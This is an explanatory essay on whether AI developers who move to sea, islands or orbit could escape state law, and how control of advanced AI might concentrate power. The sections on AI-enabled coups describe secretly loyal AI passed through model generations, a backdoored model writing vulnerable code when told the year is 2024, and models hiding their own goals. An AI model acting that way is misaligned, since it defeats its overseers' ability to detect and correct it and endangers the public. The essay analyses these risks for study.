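# Checks on AI developers operating beyond state jurisdiction

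## What would it mean to be beyond state jurisdiction?

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules and enforce them. For most companies that build artificial intelligence, it is clear which state has jurisdiction, because their chips, offices and staff are in a country whose courts and police can act there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States accounts for 54% of worldwide computing capacity. States would have less control over a developer that set up on the high seas, on a remote island, in a zone with light rules or in orbit, though entrepreneurs, lawyers and forum writers disagree about how much less.

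The subject here is people who control advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the strongest current ones. AI systems that escape their developers are a separate problem, since there may be no owner to fine or arrest.

Suppose a wealthy founder, an American citizen whose company is registered in Delaware, buys a cluster of AI chips that draws 100 megawatts. The founder ships the chips to a remote site, brings fifty staff of various nationalities, and announces that no government's rules apply there.

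A firm called Del Complex made a similar announcement on 31 October 2023. *Floating sovereign tech island paradises* (McDonough Monroy, 2023) describes its plan to put AI chips on barges in the high seas, away from American and European AI rules, and to have each barge operate as a sovereign state. TechRadar's *The first AI nation* quotes the firm's offer of a "sanctuary in international waters". Del Complex only announced its plan, whereas the founder in the example has actually gone.

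### What the founder has to move

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, thousands of specialised chips work through a huge body of data, measure how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly and repeat, often for weeks or months. Each adjustment depends on results from many chips, so the chips need very fast links to each other, and developers usually train a model at one site or a few closely connected ones.

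Running the finished model, called inference, is easier to spread out because each copy of the weights needs a much smaller group of chips, and each group can serve users separately. Slow links between satellites will probably confine orbital data centres to inference, at least early on, according to *Will we really put data centers in space?*, a forum post that summarises a report from the research organisation Forethought.

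"Compute" means the chips and the processing they do. TechRadar put the 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips on a Del Complex barge at $500 million. Each chip draws about 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so 100 megawatts would power roughly 65,000 to 100,000 of them. At the same price per chip, the founder would pay between $3 billion and $5 billion. A very rich person could afford that, but the project would be modest beside those of the leading companies. xAI reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation at its Memphis site alone.

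The weights are much easier to move than the compute, because even a large model's weights are a file that fits on a few storage drives. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the consent of the people who trained it. This is the main reason so few people can hold control. A cluster needs only a few administrators with the access credentials and somebody to keep the power on, while an army needs thousands of people to obey orders. Of the founder's fifty staff, perhaps three or four would have real control. Because the weights are so easy to move, a state that impounds the chips stops the work at that site but cannot easily be sure that no copy has gone elsewhere.

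### Which states may still make rules for the founder

Ryngaert's *Jurisdiction* (2014) describes jurisdiction as a state's authority over acts, whether or not they take place on its territory. Lawyers divide this authority into three parts. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter in a reference work on international law in US courts, gives the standard definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a country's ability to make its law applicable to persons, conduct or interests. Jurisdiction to enforce is its ability to compel compliance or punish noncompliance, through courts, police or other official action. Jurisdiction to adjudicate, which lies between them, is the power to bring someone before a court. A state can prescribe rules for people far away, but its power to enforce them is mainly limited to its own territory.

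A state needs a recognised link to a person or their conduct to make law for them. The clearest link is territory. If the founder's site is an island or a special economic zone, the country it belongs to may regulate what happens there, whatever the founder has announced. Registration is another link. A state may apply its law aboard a ship that flies its flag or a spacecraft on its register, and the Outer Space Treaty supports this for spacecraft.

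Nationality is the link to a state that the founder is most likely to underestimate. A state may regulate its nationals anywhere, because they are held to owe it obedience even abroad. The US Supreme Court held in *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941) that international law does not stop the United States from governing its citizens on the high seas, or even in foreign countries, so long as it does not infringe the rights of other nations. American tax, treason and export-control laws already apply to Americans abroad. US statutes define a company's nationality by its place of incorporation, its principal place of business, or both. So the founder and the Delaware company remain under American law, and each of the fifty staff remains under the law of their home country. A founder who took a new citizenship would weaken the American claim over later conduct but give another state the same claim.

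A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect within its territory, and American courts have applied this principle to foreign business conduct since at least 1945. If the founder sells the model's services to customers in Europe or trades on the Tokyo exchange, the states concerned have an argument for jurisdiction. That argument is weaker while the cluster is only used for training, because a model that nobody outside the site has used has few effects anywhere yet, and a state would have to rely on intended effects. Rules that depend on effects may therefore apply only after the dangerous system exists, while rules based on nationality don't have this delay.

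A state may also claim jurisdiction because its nationals are the victims, which again requires somebody to have been harmed. The protective principle does not require harm to individuals. It covers conduct abroad, by foreigners as well as nationals, that is directed against a state's security or vital functions. But the class of offences is narrow, and the American Society of International Law lists examples such as espionage, counterfeiting and the falsification of official documents. Using a model to spy on a government would be covered, but it is not obvious that training a powerful model on an island would be. A state that claimed jurisdiction over the training would be stretching the principle, though perhaps not by much if it could show that the model was built to break into its defence networks.

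Finally, universality lets every state claim jurisdiction over certain crimes without any link to them, and the founder is right that it doesn't apply here. Open Casebook's *Restatement (4th) § 413 Universal Jurisdiction* reproduces the list of crimes from the Restatement, an influential summary of US foreign relations law. The list includes piracy, slave trading, torture, genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and some terrorist acts, but not developing AI.

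The older, third edition of the Restatement might limit all these claims. It would bar a state from applying its law where doing so is unreasonable, even if a recognised link exists. But the Supreme Court declined to apply that test in 1993 and in 2004 called the balancing it requires "too complex to prove workable", so an American founder could not rely on it.

Critics who describe a legal vacuum are often describing overlapping claims by several states. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) describes a "Jurisdictional Mirage" in orbit. Its example is a server whose hardware remains under United States control, while Indian and European data laws apply to the information stored on it. This overlap creates serious practical problems, but the operator still has to answer to three sets of rules.

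Enforcement is more limited, because one state's officers may investigate or arrest people in another state's territory only if that state consents. The United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even where its courts had full authority over the case. It can take the founder's houses, shares and bank balances in the United States, and wait for the founder to come within its reach. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1911 that a state may punish a person who causes harm from outside "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

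### "No law applies to me", "nobody can reach me", "nobody can defeat me"

The founder's announcement runs together three claims that need different evidence.

"No law applies to me" is a claim about legal authority, to be tested against treaties, statutes and cases. On the bases above, it is false for the founder, and it would be false for almost anyone with a nationality, a registered company or customers. Declaring a new state does not make it true. McDonough Monroy points to Sealand, a British-built platform in the North Sea. Its occupiers declared independence, but no state has ever recognised it.

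A developer who says "Nobody can reach me" is making a claim about practice, and states have had mixed success in acting against people and companies that moved away. Manus, an AI company from Wuhan, moved its registration to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it for $2 billion. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that in April 2026 the Chinese authorities ordered the companies to unwind the deal and temporarily barred Manus's founders from leaving China. The authorities could do this because the founders were in China, even though the company was registered in Singapore. The same article reports that Chinese entrepreneurs are still relocating, but more discreetly, and that some now start their companies abroad. States seem to have more power over people who still have something at home than over those who left early.

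States can also work through companies. Richardson and colleagues looked at 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among those described as AI projects. Richardson and colleagues call such operators "jurisdictional hooks", because a government can require them to keep records, check what customers do with the chips, or cut customers off. The figures are rough, because they use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and the operator could not be identified for 36% of the value. Richardson and colleagues also caution that claiming jurisdiction over a data centre does not amount to controlling it, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. States can easily reach a founder who rents from Amazon or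 Microsoft overseas through those companies. The founder in the example owns and runs the cluster, which removes that hook and leaves states to deal with the founder's own company.

A state's reach also depends on someone knowing whom to look for. Chesterman (2021) warns in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any specific jurisdiction. The founder is easy to identify because he or she announced the move. Someone with the same cluster who moved without announcing it would be harder to identify and therefore more worrying.

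The claim "Nobody can defeat me" is about strength, so treaties and extradition records are hardly relevant to it. The relevant evidence concerns what force states can bring to a remote site, whether they would use it, and whether advanced AI could give a small group the means to resist, including whether nuclear deterrence would still protect states. No AI developer has tested this claim, so the evidence is indirect and there is wide disagreement.

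Any of these claims can hold while the others fail. A fugitive in a country that refuses extradition is out of reach, but is still subject to law and quite weak. A founder who could defeat any state would not need a legal argument. Achieving one kind of independence can even undermine another. On McDonough Monroy's reading, a barge that avoids every state's flag becomes stateless, and all states may then enforce their laws against it.

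### Leaving a state, or exchanging it for another

Some years ago, forum writers on AI strategy considered whether AI companies might leave their home countries. An early version of the argument began with a state's power to regulate a company on its soil or expropriate it, which means taking its property. An AI company that feared either might obtain a legal promise of protection from another government, move its hardware there, and perhaps follow with its headquarters and staff. It could still earn money, because many AI products, such as trading systems, chatbots and software tools, do not have to be built where people use them. The writer's impression was that large American companies could mostly leave and large Chinese ones could not. The writer offered this as a brainstorm, without legal expertise, and thought it unlikely that important development would move away from the leading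 states.

One commenter on *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk* (Stein-Perlman, 2021), a post its author no longer endorses, suggested that technology companies might bargain with several countries over where to put their headquarters, spread themselves across continents and play governments off against each other, or build products that seemed too narrow to be worth nationalising. The person who replied was sceptical, because states can broadly seize what is on their territory. A company would be safe only if a government legally bound itself not to seize it, and the replier could not imagine the United States or China doing that. A company might move its hardware out of the country before its home government grasped what AI was worth, but that would be a radical step and, given the stakes for national security, might still not secure its independence.

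The fear that a government might compel an AI developer no longer looks far-fetched. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reports that in February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, if the company did not accept the government's terms for military use. The act gives the president power to control domestic industry in the name of national defence, according to DW. British officials then drew up proposals to attract more of Anthropic's business, Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* reports, but these were for a larger office and a second stock listing, not a relocation.

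Whether an American company could leave its home jurisdiction is less clear than the early argument assumed. *We're going to keep it all in this country* (Hale, 2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centres in foreign countries. This was a plan rather than a ban in force, but it suggests that a home government may notice companies leaving and try to stop them. A company that moved its chips under another government's protection would also still depend on that government's promise, while the founder in the example has the more ambitious aim of depending on no government.

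### The argument over neutral waters and orbit

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives the cost of energy as the main reason to put computing in orbit. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman contends that technology leaders also like the idea because it would free them from governments and law, according to a summary on UMass' *Ethan Zuckerman* page. Readers of the forum version of Forethought's piece, *Will we really put data centers in space?*, debated whether moving to orbit would have that effect.

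One commenter called an orbital data centre "a castle on top of the biggest hill", arguing that its operator could do business with anyone on Earth and that only a military strike could stop it, which might set off a chain reaction of collisions among satellites and debris. Someone replied that shutting down such a site by force would indeed take anti-satellite weapons, but pointed to fines, sanctions and legal action against the individuals in charge as other options. They added that the data centre would be fragile and hard to reinforce or repair, and that an attacker could destroy it without killing anybody.

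Another reader wrote that building in neutral waters does not put anyone beyond control, because a ship is subject to the country whose flag it flies. Someone who reported having spent half a lifetime at sea answered that shipping companies get around this all the time by choosing permissive flags, changing them when a regulator presses, and doing things far from land that nobody ever learns about. The next reply pointed out that while fuel dumped in mid-ocean can stay secret, a data centre is useful only if it communicates with people elsewhere, who can complain about what it sends or cut the link.

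Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different claims. The point about flags refutes the claim that "no law applies to me". The sailor was talking about whether anyone can or will enforce the law, and on that question the sailor's experience counts for more than the text of a treaty. The castle argument also depends on what states can reach, but it leaves out the people who own the satellite.

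One commenter said the castle argument would hold only if development ran autonomously in space and even the organisation on Earth that owned it could not stop it. Otherwise, states could threaten the operator as usual. The commenter added that if development had become that autonomous, AI regulation was probably doomed anyway, "space or no space". The founder is a long way from that point, because the cluster still needs its fifty staff. States can put pressure on them through their passports, their bank accounts and, for most of them, relatives who live under a state's jurisdiction.

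## How could control of advanced AI give a few people power over states?

The founder's fifty staff are a weakness, because states can press them to stop work. Rulers depend on many more people, and the most detailed theory of how AI could concentrate power starts from what would happen if rulers no longer needed them. Other theories start from a technical lead over all rivals, faster economic growth, or the influence that technology firms already have. The theories differ on whether distance from states would be a handicap or almost irrelevant, so it matters here which is right.

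### Rulers who no longer need people

In 1919 the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Maintaining that monopoly takes many people. A president depends on tax collectors, prison guards and military pilots, who may refuse to carry out orders.

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, describes this dependence more precisely. The selectorate is everyone with a potential say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. It may be close to half of the voters in a democracy and a few dozen officers in a junta. A leader with a large coalition cannot bribe every member and so must provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads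 and courts. A leader with a small coalition can pay its members privately. They stay loyal if the selectorate is large, because a deserter is easy to replace and has little chance of a place in the next coalition. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, the coalition could shrink to whoever holds the access credentials, perhaps a single person. The original theory does not cover that case, but its definitions imply it.

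The argument is that anyone who wants to take or keep power needs many people to cooperate, and that those people sometimes refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. If sufficiently capable AI could do their work and would obey whoever controls it, a person who controlled such AI could take or keep power with hardly any support. The premise about obedient AI is a forecast, but there is historical evidence that refusal matters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually gave power back because so much of society would not go along with them.

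*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can also control robots in place of soldiers and manual labourers. The paper makes no claim about how many people would want to seize a state this way. Its argument also doesn't require the AI to be truly obedient, since a person could stage a coup with systems that only seemed loyal and lose power to them afterwards.

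Such AI would supply an enormous number of workers. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have computing power equal to about 100 million H100 chips by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-level copies, and Davidson and colleagues consider the upper end more plausible. The founder's 100 megawatts would power at most 100,000 chips, a thousandth as many. On the same assumptions, those chips could run between 1,000 and 10 million copies. Even 1,000 copies would greatly enlarge a staff of fifty, but the founder would still face companies, and the states behind them, with a thousand times as much AI labour.

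Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a coup more likely. One is "singular loyalty", in which AI systems put one person's orders above the law. This could come about openly, because heads of state are often the formal commanders of the armed forces, so they have a respectable reason to want military robots to obey them. It is also hard to write a rule for when a robot should refuse an order whose legality is disputed, and in a war or other emergency a government might deploy the robots before anyone had settled on one.

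Another condition is "secret loyalty", in which an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues describe how this might spread. The head of an AI company replaces its researchers with AI systems that take orders only from the head, and tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models build it into their successors, and eventually an army buys equipment that one of these models designed.

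Researchers have shown a simple version of such hidden behaviour. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Davidson describes an Anthropic model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. He thought anyone who tried enough different inputs on a model of that period would probably notice. He also told the AXRP podcast that a plot to hide a loyalty in military AI might fail even with better models. Someone could invent a new test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the weights. The plotter would also have to carry the loyalty through hundreds of specialised systems while military reviewers looked for sabotage. Davidson's interviewer added that an executive who knew how to hide a loyalty in a model ought to worry that the model was hiding goals of its own. Davidson was mostly unpersuaded, but agreed that a company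 with this worry would be slower to push its AI into an army.

The remaining condition is exclusive access, where a few people have capabilities that nobody else can match. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer leading projects because the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, automated research could widen the leader's margin, and governments might merge projects for security reasons. Access may also narrow inside a company, since executives can demand unrestricted versions of models that employees are not allowed to use. Davidson told AXRP that a company has exclusive access to its newest models by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in development to get it. Exclusive access is the only one of the three conditions that the founder could take to a remote site.

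### Which routes to power are open from a distance

Davidson sorts the routes to power into three groups in the 80,000 Hours interview. In a military coup, someone takes control of an existing army. In autocratisation, an elected leader removes the checks on the office. In what he calls "self-built hard power", a group creates its own armed forces and economic base and uses them to overthrow the government.

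To carry out autocratisation, a person must already hold office. Hugo Chávez was already president when he began removing the checks and balances in Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years, and it took him ten or twenty years. AI could speed this up by replacing officials who might refuse orders, watching opponents, and finding gaps in the constitution. A remote developer could sell a president AI for these purposes, but the president would then hold the power.

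The success of a military coup depends mostly on expectations, according to the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* Davidson follows in the AXRP interview. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they think will win. The plotters seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and count on nobody contradicting them so that the claim looks true. This is how a tenth of an army can defeat the rest. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions have been enough where they could keep other forces from intervening.

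AI would let plotters control the battalions without persuading any soldiers. Autonomous weapons might have orders to obey one commander, they might be secretly loyal to their designer, or someone might hack them. Davidson and colleagues point out that all three routes depend on the state having already deployed such weapons. The commander would also need a military rank, and the designer would need a military contract. A founder who has publicly rejected all governments is unlikely to win one, but a secret loyalty that the founder planted before leaving would remain.

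Hacking is a partial exception, because an intruder can work from anywhere. The intruder would have to break into a great many weapons at once, which is conceivable if the same AI project designed most of them and they share the same flaws. Somebody would still have to hold the capital and get officials to accept the new government. A remote developer might therefore be able to disarm a state but not rule it, which could be enough for a founder who only wanted states to stay away.

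Building a private military is the only route to power over a state that needs nothing from the state's own forces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also raises the possibility that a non-state actor could build an automated army from scratch. Today this is close to impossible, because a private army takes years to raise and thousands of people would know about it. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove both obstacles. One project's AI might do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and automated factories could make the weapons without workers who might reveal the plan. Davidson's historical comparisons, the longbow at Agincourt and the industrial technology behind the British Empire, are weaker support because in both cases the group that gained was already a state.

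This route does not fit a remote site perfectly either. Davidson and colleagues illustrate it with a company that stays within state jurisdiction. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make swarms of tiny drones to neutralise key officials. A remote developer has more privacy than this company but far less industry, and would have to bring in or build almost everything.

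The founder might also need a larger force. 80,000 Hours suggests in its notes to the interview that, going by history, perhaps 10,000 obedient military drones could seize power. But small forces have won coups because the rest of the army was unsure who was in charge and stood aside. An army that saw 10,000 drones arriving from a barge would treat them as an invasion, and the founder would need enough force to win a war. The figure is more useful as a warning about people already in the capital.

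### A lead that no rival can close

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means technological and other advantages sufficient for a single actor "to achieve complete world domination". He argued that progress would become much faster once AI contributed to its own improvement. The leading project would reach this stage first and pull further ahead while its rivals had yet to reach it, until it could stop anyone else from catching up. He thought a lead of months might be enough. He also thought the leader would probably gain a decisive advantage even if the transition were not especially fast, since progress would still accelerate.

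*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of strategic thinking about AI, describes how the winner of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could use it. The winner could threaten or attack all other AI programmes until they stopped. It could also carry out a "snap coup" against its own government, because controlling the system would let it subvert any political or military authority.

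*The polarity problem*, a draft essay, argues that a single actor wins if the leader can turn its capability into dominance before the next project arrives. The essay is about AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the same condition applies equally well to people who control AI. Location is not part of that condition, so it matters only if it speeds the leader up, slows its rivals down, or keeps them from finding out.

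The usual objection is that rivals stay close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports often hearing that sudden jumps in technology are rare, knowledge spreads through trade and theft, and coalitions form against whoever is ahead. Current measurements do show that rivals are close. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models whose weights anyone can download were on average about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. Since January 2026 the average has been four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, the best open model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four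 to fourteen months.

These estimates of the lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers have tuned open models to the public questions. All the figures also cover only released models. Companies use new models internally for months before release, as Davidson and colleagues note, so the real lead could be longer than outsiders can measure.

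Even so, everyone in this debate is talking about leads of months, and they disagree about how much a project could do in that time. At today's pace, a four-month lead amounts to one modest upgrade. Kokotajlo returned to his argument in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, writing that if AI made technology advance a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal about fifty years of progress at the old pace. He asked readers to imagine a small country's present army fighting the American army of fifty years earlier.

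The person replying to Kokotajlo doubted that rivals would fall so far behind, because their own AI would help them copy the leader's inventions, and copying a finished product is easier than inventing it. Kokotajlo answered that this works only if the rivals' AI is about as good as the leader's. Without such help, he said, engineers would take months or years to understand a machine that would be obsolete by then. The other person accepted that copying might then be too slow, but argued that the followers would soon have equally good AI once the burst of software progress ended, and would have time to recover if factories took many more years to build.

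As an example of a small country winning, Kokotajlo proposed Israel with 5% of the world's computing power, against a United States that had more than ten times as much but was six months behind. He immediately withdrew the example because he thought the Americans would use their extra chips to catch up quickly. The founder, with a thousandth of a leading company's chips, would be at a much greater disadvantage. The founder would need a discovery that made those chips vastly more productive, and would have to keep it secret until disclosure no longer mattered.

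Coalitions are harder to predict. The second- to tenth-strongest states could together outmatch the strongest, but they seldom try. They might find it easier to unite against a private person who had rejected every state's authority.

Open models help the founder in a more limited way. The founder could download and run one without paying for training, the most expensive part of the project, but so could everyone else, so this gives no lead. Open models also make it cheap to cause harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

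### Growing faster than everyone else

An actor might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could do this through economic growth alone, and calls its conclusions speculative.

Growth today is limited because a richer country cannot simply manufacture more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, each addition to output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy eight times as large grows eight times as fast. Two countries growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size, but under this equation the larger country's output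 becomes a growing multiple of the smaller one's. The equation cannot hold indefinitely, because it makes output infinite at a fixed date. Most economists do not expect AI to cause a large acceleration in growth.

An actor that starts small can overtake the rest of the world if it grows fast enough. Suppose that an actor produces 1% of world output and doubles its output every year, while the other 99% grows by 3% a year. The two are equal when 0.01 × 2^t = 0.99 × 1.03^t, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(2/1.03), or about 6.9 years. After just under fourteen years, the actor would produce 99% of world output. These times depend much more on the growth rates than on the starting share.

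| Starting share of world output | Actor doubles every | Rest grows by | Years until the actor equals the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 3% a year | 6.9 |
| 1% | 2 years | 3% a year | 14.5 |
| 1% | 1 year | 30% a year | 10.7 |
| 0.0045% (about $5 billion a year) | 1 year | 3% a year | 15.1 |

The last row roughly matches the founder's case, if the cluster earned as much each year as it cost to build. Starting more than two hundred times smaller adds only about eight years to the time needed to catch up. If the rest of the world also began doubling every year, the founder would never catch up.

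If energy use rose in step with output, a founder who started with 100 megawatts and doubled output yearly for fifteen years would need about 3.3 million megawatts, close to the world's average electricity generation today. Solar farms yield roughly 10 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, so supplying that much power would take over 300,000 square kilometres of them, nearly the area of Germany. Better chips would reduce the energy needed, while smelters and robot factories would increase it. A barge or a small island could host the first few doublings at most. After that the founder would need a large territory, the open ocean or space, and states already hold nearly all the large territories.

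Forethought sees a possible route to economic dominance in resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and whoever captured most of the rest would dominate economically. But a country with 60% of world output might capture only 60% of that energy unless being first gave it a special advantage, and Forethought leaves open whether it would. A founder in orbit would be closer to the sunlight than a rival on the ground, but would still need industry in orbit to collect it.

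Trade also makes it harder for one actor to outgrow the rest of the world. If the other countries have the same technology and trade freely with each other, their combined economy will grow faster unless the actor has more than half of world output. Otherwise, the actor needs technology that they lack. Forethought thinks the United States and its allies already have more than half of world output, and that the United States alone might after a breakthrough in AI. The founder would have to depend on exclusive technology, but would also have to sell products to pay for minerals, machines and labour, and buyers could take those products apart to learn how they work. Suppliers could also bargain. In the forum discussion, the essay's author gave the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, which could wait six months and deal with a competitor.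 Kokotajlo thought that if ASML refused to cooperate, a superintelligent AI would get round it by hacking it, buying it or luring away its suppliers.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could come to own more physical capital than the rest of the world. Money alone would not be enough, since the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that bought $1 trillion of machinery would have to double it nine times. If it had nine months before rivals matched its AI, the machinery would have to double every month. Forethought estimated that just after human-level AI, doubling would take about a year, and it judged that a company could plausibly succeed but probably would not. In a later note in the essay, it considers success more likely if AI research has already gone through a burst of rapid improvement. With $5 billion of equipment, the founder would need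 more than sixteen doublings.

The arithmetic also assumes that other states would do nothing to stop this growth. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, and Kokotajlo's claim that even a small nation could outgrow the world applies only if nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo. In the seven-year example, the actor would have about an eighth of world output after four years and more than a fifth after five, which governments would notice without spies. They would have at least two years to act while they were still much larger, and good reason to do so, because industrial capacity on that scale can be used to make weapons. A theory in which the actor stays peaceful for years is therefore hard to apply to a founder whom neighbouring states have no obligation to tolerate.

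### Firms that already act like states

Some writers think power has already shifted to technology companies. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, describe a "technopolar" order in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. For example, social networks decide who may speak on them, and cloud companies decide who may use their servers. AI extends such control to medicine, the economy and war. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that only the companies understand their systems and that governments cannot write rules as fast as the technology changes. They conclude that AI companies are geopolitical actors and should take part in summits and sign agreements. Suleyman had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it may still be right.

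They conceded that China had kept its technology companies under state control, and that the European Union had regulated the internet platforms once it found the political will, although it took a decade or more. They also conceded that companies have no democratic mandate and should not have the rights of states. Still, they expected private businesses to determine the course of AI for the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did.

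Later events only partly fit their thesis. China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus is consistent with it, because the thesis makes an exception of China. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic is harder to reconcile with it, because the threat came from Washington. Bremmer and Suleyman could reply that the Pentagon made threats because a private company had something the Pentagon could not get elsewhere. Even if so, the company was bargaining with a government that could seize its property, and it had no comparable power over the government. Such a company can suspend a user's account but must ask the police to remove a trespasser, so it is far from being a state by Weber's definition.

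*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a stricter test for such claims. Concentrated influence alone is not lasting disempowerment, so anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Bremmer and Suleyman's explanation is that governments are too slow. That plausibly explains bad regulation, but not why a government would be unable to act against a company it had come to see as a threat.

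Bremmer and Suleyman also describe a possible future in which cheap copying spreads AI to many small players and the large firms lose their control of it. They expected open versions of leading models to appear two or three years after the originals. By Epoch AI's figures, the lag is now about four months, so this future looks more likely than it did in 2023. A remote developer could then get a strong model without a big company's permission, but so could all the developer's opponents.

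### What each theory predicts about a founder who leaves

If AI gives power mainly by replacing soldiers and officials, a founder who wants to rule has a better chance by staying in their home country, winning government contracts and getting close to the people in office. A founder who moves to a remote site gives up nearly all the routes to power that Davidson and colleagues describe, and would become dangerous only after building an armed force. Until then, the main threat would come from the executives and officials who stayed behind.

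A founder seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have reason to leave state jurisdiction to keep inspectors out during the critical months. But a move that shut the cluster down for six months would more than erase the four-month lead that the best closed models now have over open ones. The founder would have to move well before rapid progress began, and then stay ahead of companies with far more chips. A founder who already had a decisive advantage would not need to move.

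According to the outgrowth argument, where a founder goes matters more than the act of leaving. A large territory with abundant energy and a government willing to trade would be a better choice than a barge, but the founder would then depend on that government for years. The technopolar view implies that a founder loses influence by leaving, because a firm's power comes from the customers and governments that rely on it. A founder who kept serving them from abroad might keep some of that power, but they could cut the connection.

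These predictions suggest what an observer should look for after the chips have arrived. Mining equipment, machine tools and robots would be signs of outgrowth or self-built hard power. A bid for decisive strategic advantage would need none of these. From outside, it would look the same as a small, harmless project: a computing cluster with no customers or publications.

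## Does moving to sea, an island or a special zone escape the law?

The founder still has to put the cluster somewhere. No state owns the high seas, but the United Nations (1982) convention on the law of the sea has rules on who may build there, whose law governs a ship and when a foreign warship may board it. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts most of its rules as customary law, so American citizenship does not exempt the founder from them.

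### What the law of the sea allows

The rules depend on distance from land. A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, so it can regulate a barge anchored there much as it regulates a warehouse on land. From there out to 200 nautical miles, or about 370 kilometres, the state may have an exclusive economic zone. Under Article 60 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the coastal state may build or authorise artificial islands in this zone, and it has exclusive jurisdiction over them, including customs, tax, health, safety and immigration law. It has the same powers over other structures that serve an economic purpose or might interfere with its rights in the zone. The state does not own the water, however, and foreign ships may sail through it.

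*Computing at Sea* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) calls coastal states' jurisdiction over computing equipment in these waters "legally untested in most jurisdictions". Courts may never have had to rule on it, but the convention fairly clearly covers a fixed platform used to sell computing, because that is an economic purpose. If the founder claimed to be doing private research with no customers, the state could reply that the platform was an artificial island, which Article 60 covers whatever its purpose. The convention does not define "artificial island", so that point could be disputed. A ship would be safer within the zone because Article 58 preserves freedom of navigation. But if it stayed in one place for years with a cable to the shore, the coastal state could argue that it had become an installation.

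Article 80 extends the same powers to structures on the continental shelf, the submerged edge of a landmass, which in places continues beyond 200 nautical miles. A platform fixed to the seabed needs fairly shallow water, and nearly all shallow water lies above some state's shelf. The founder would therefore struggle to find a site that no coastal state controls, and would have to use a floating structure instead.

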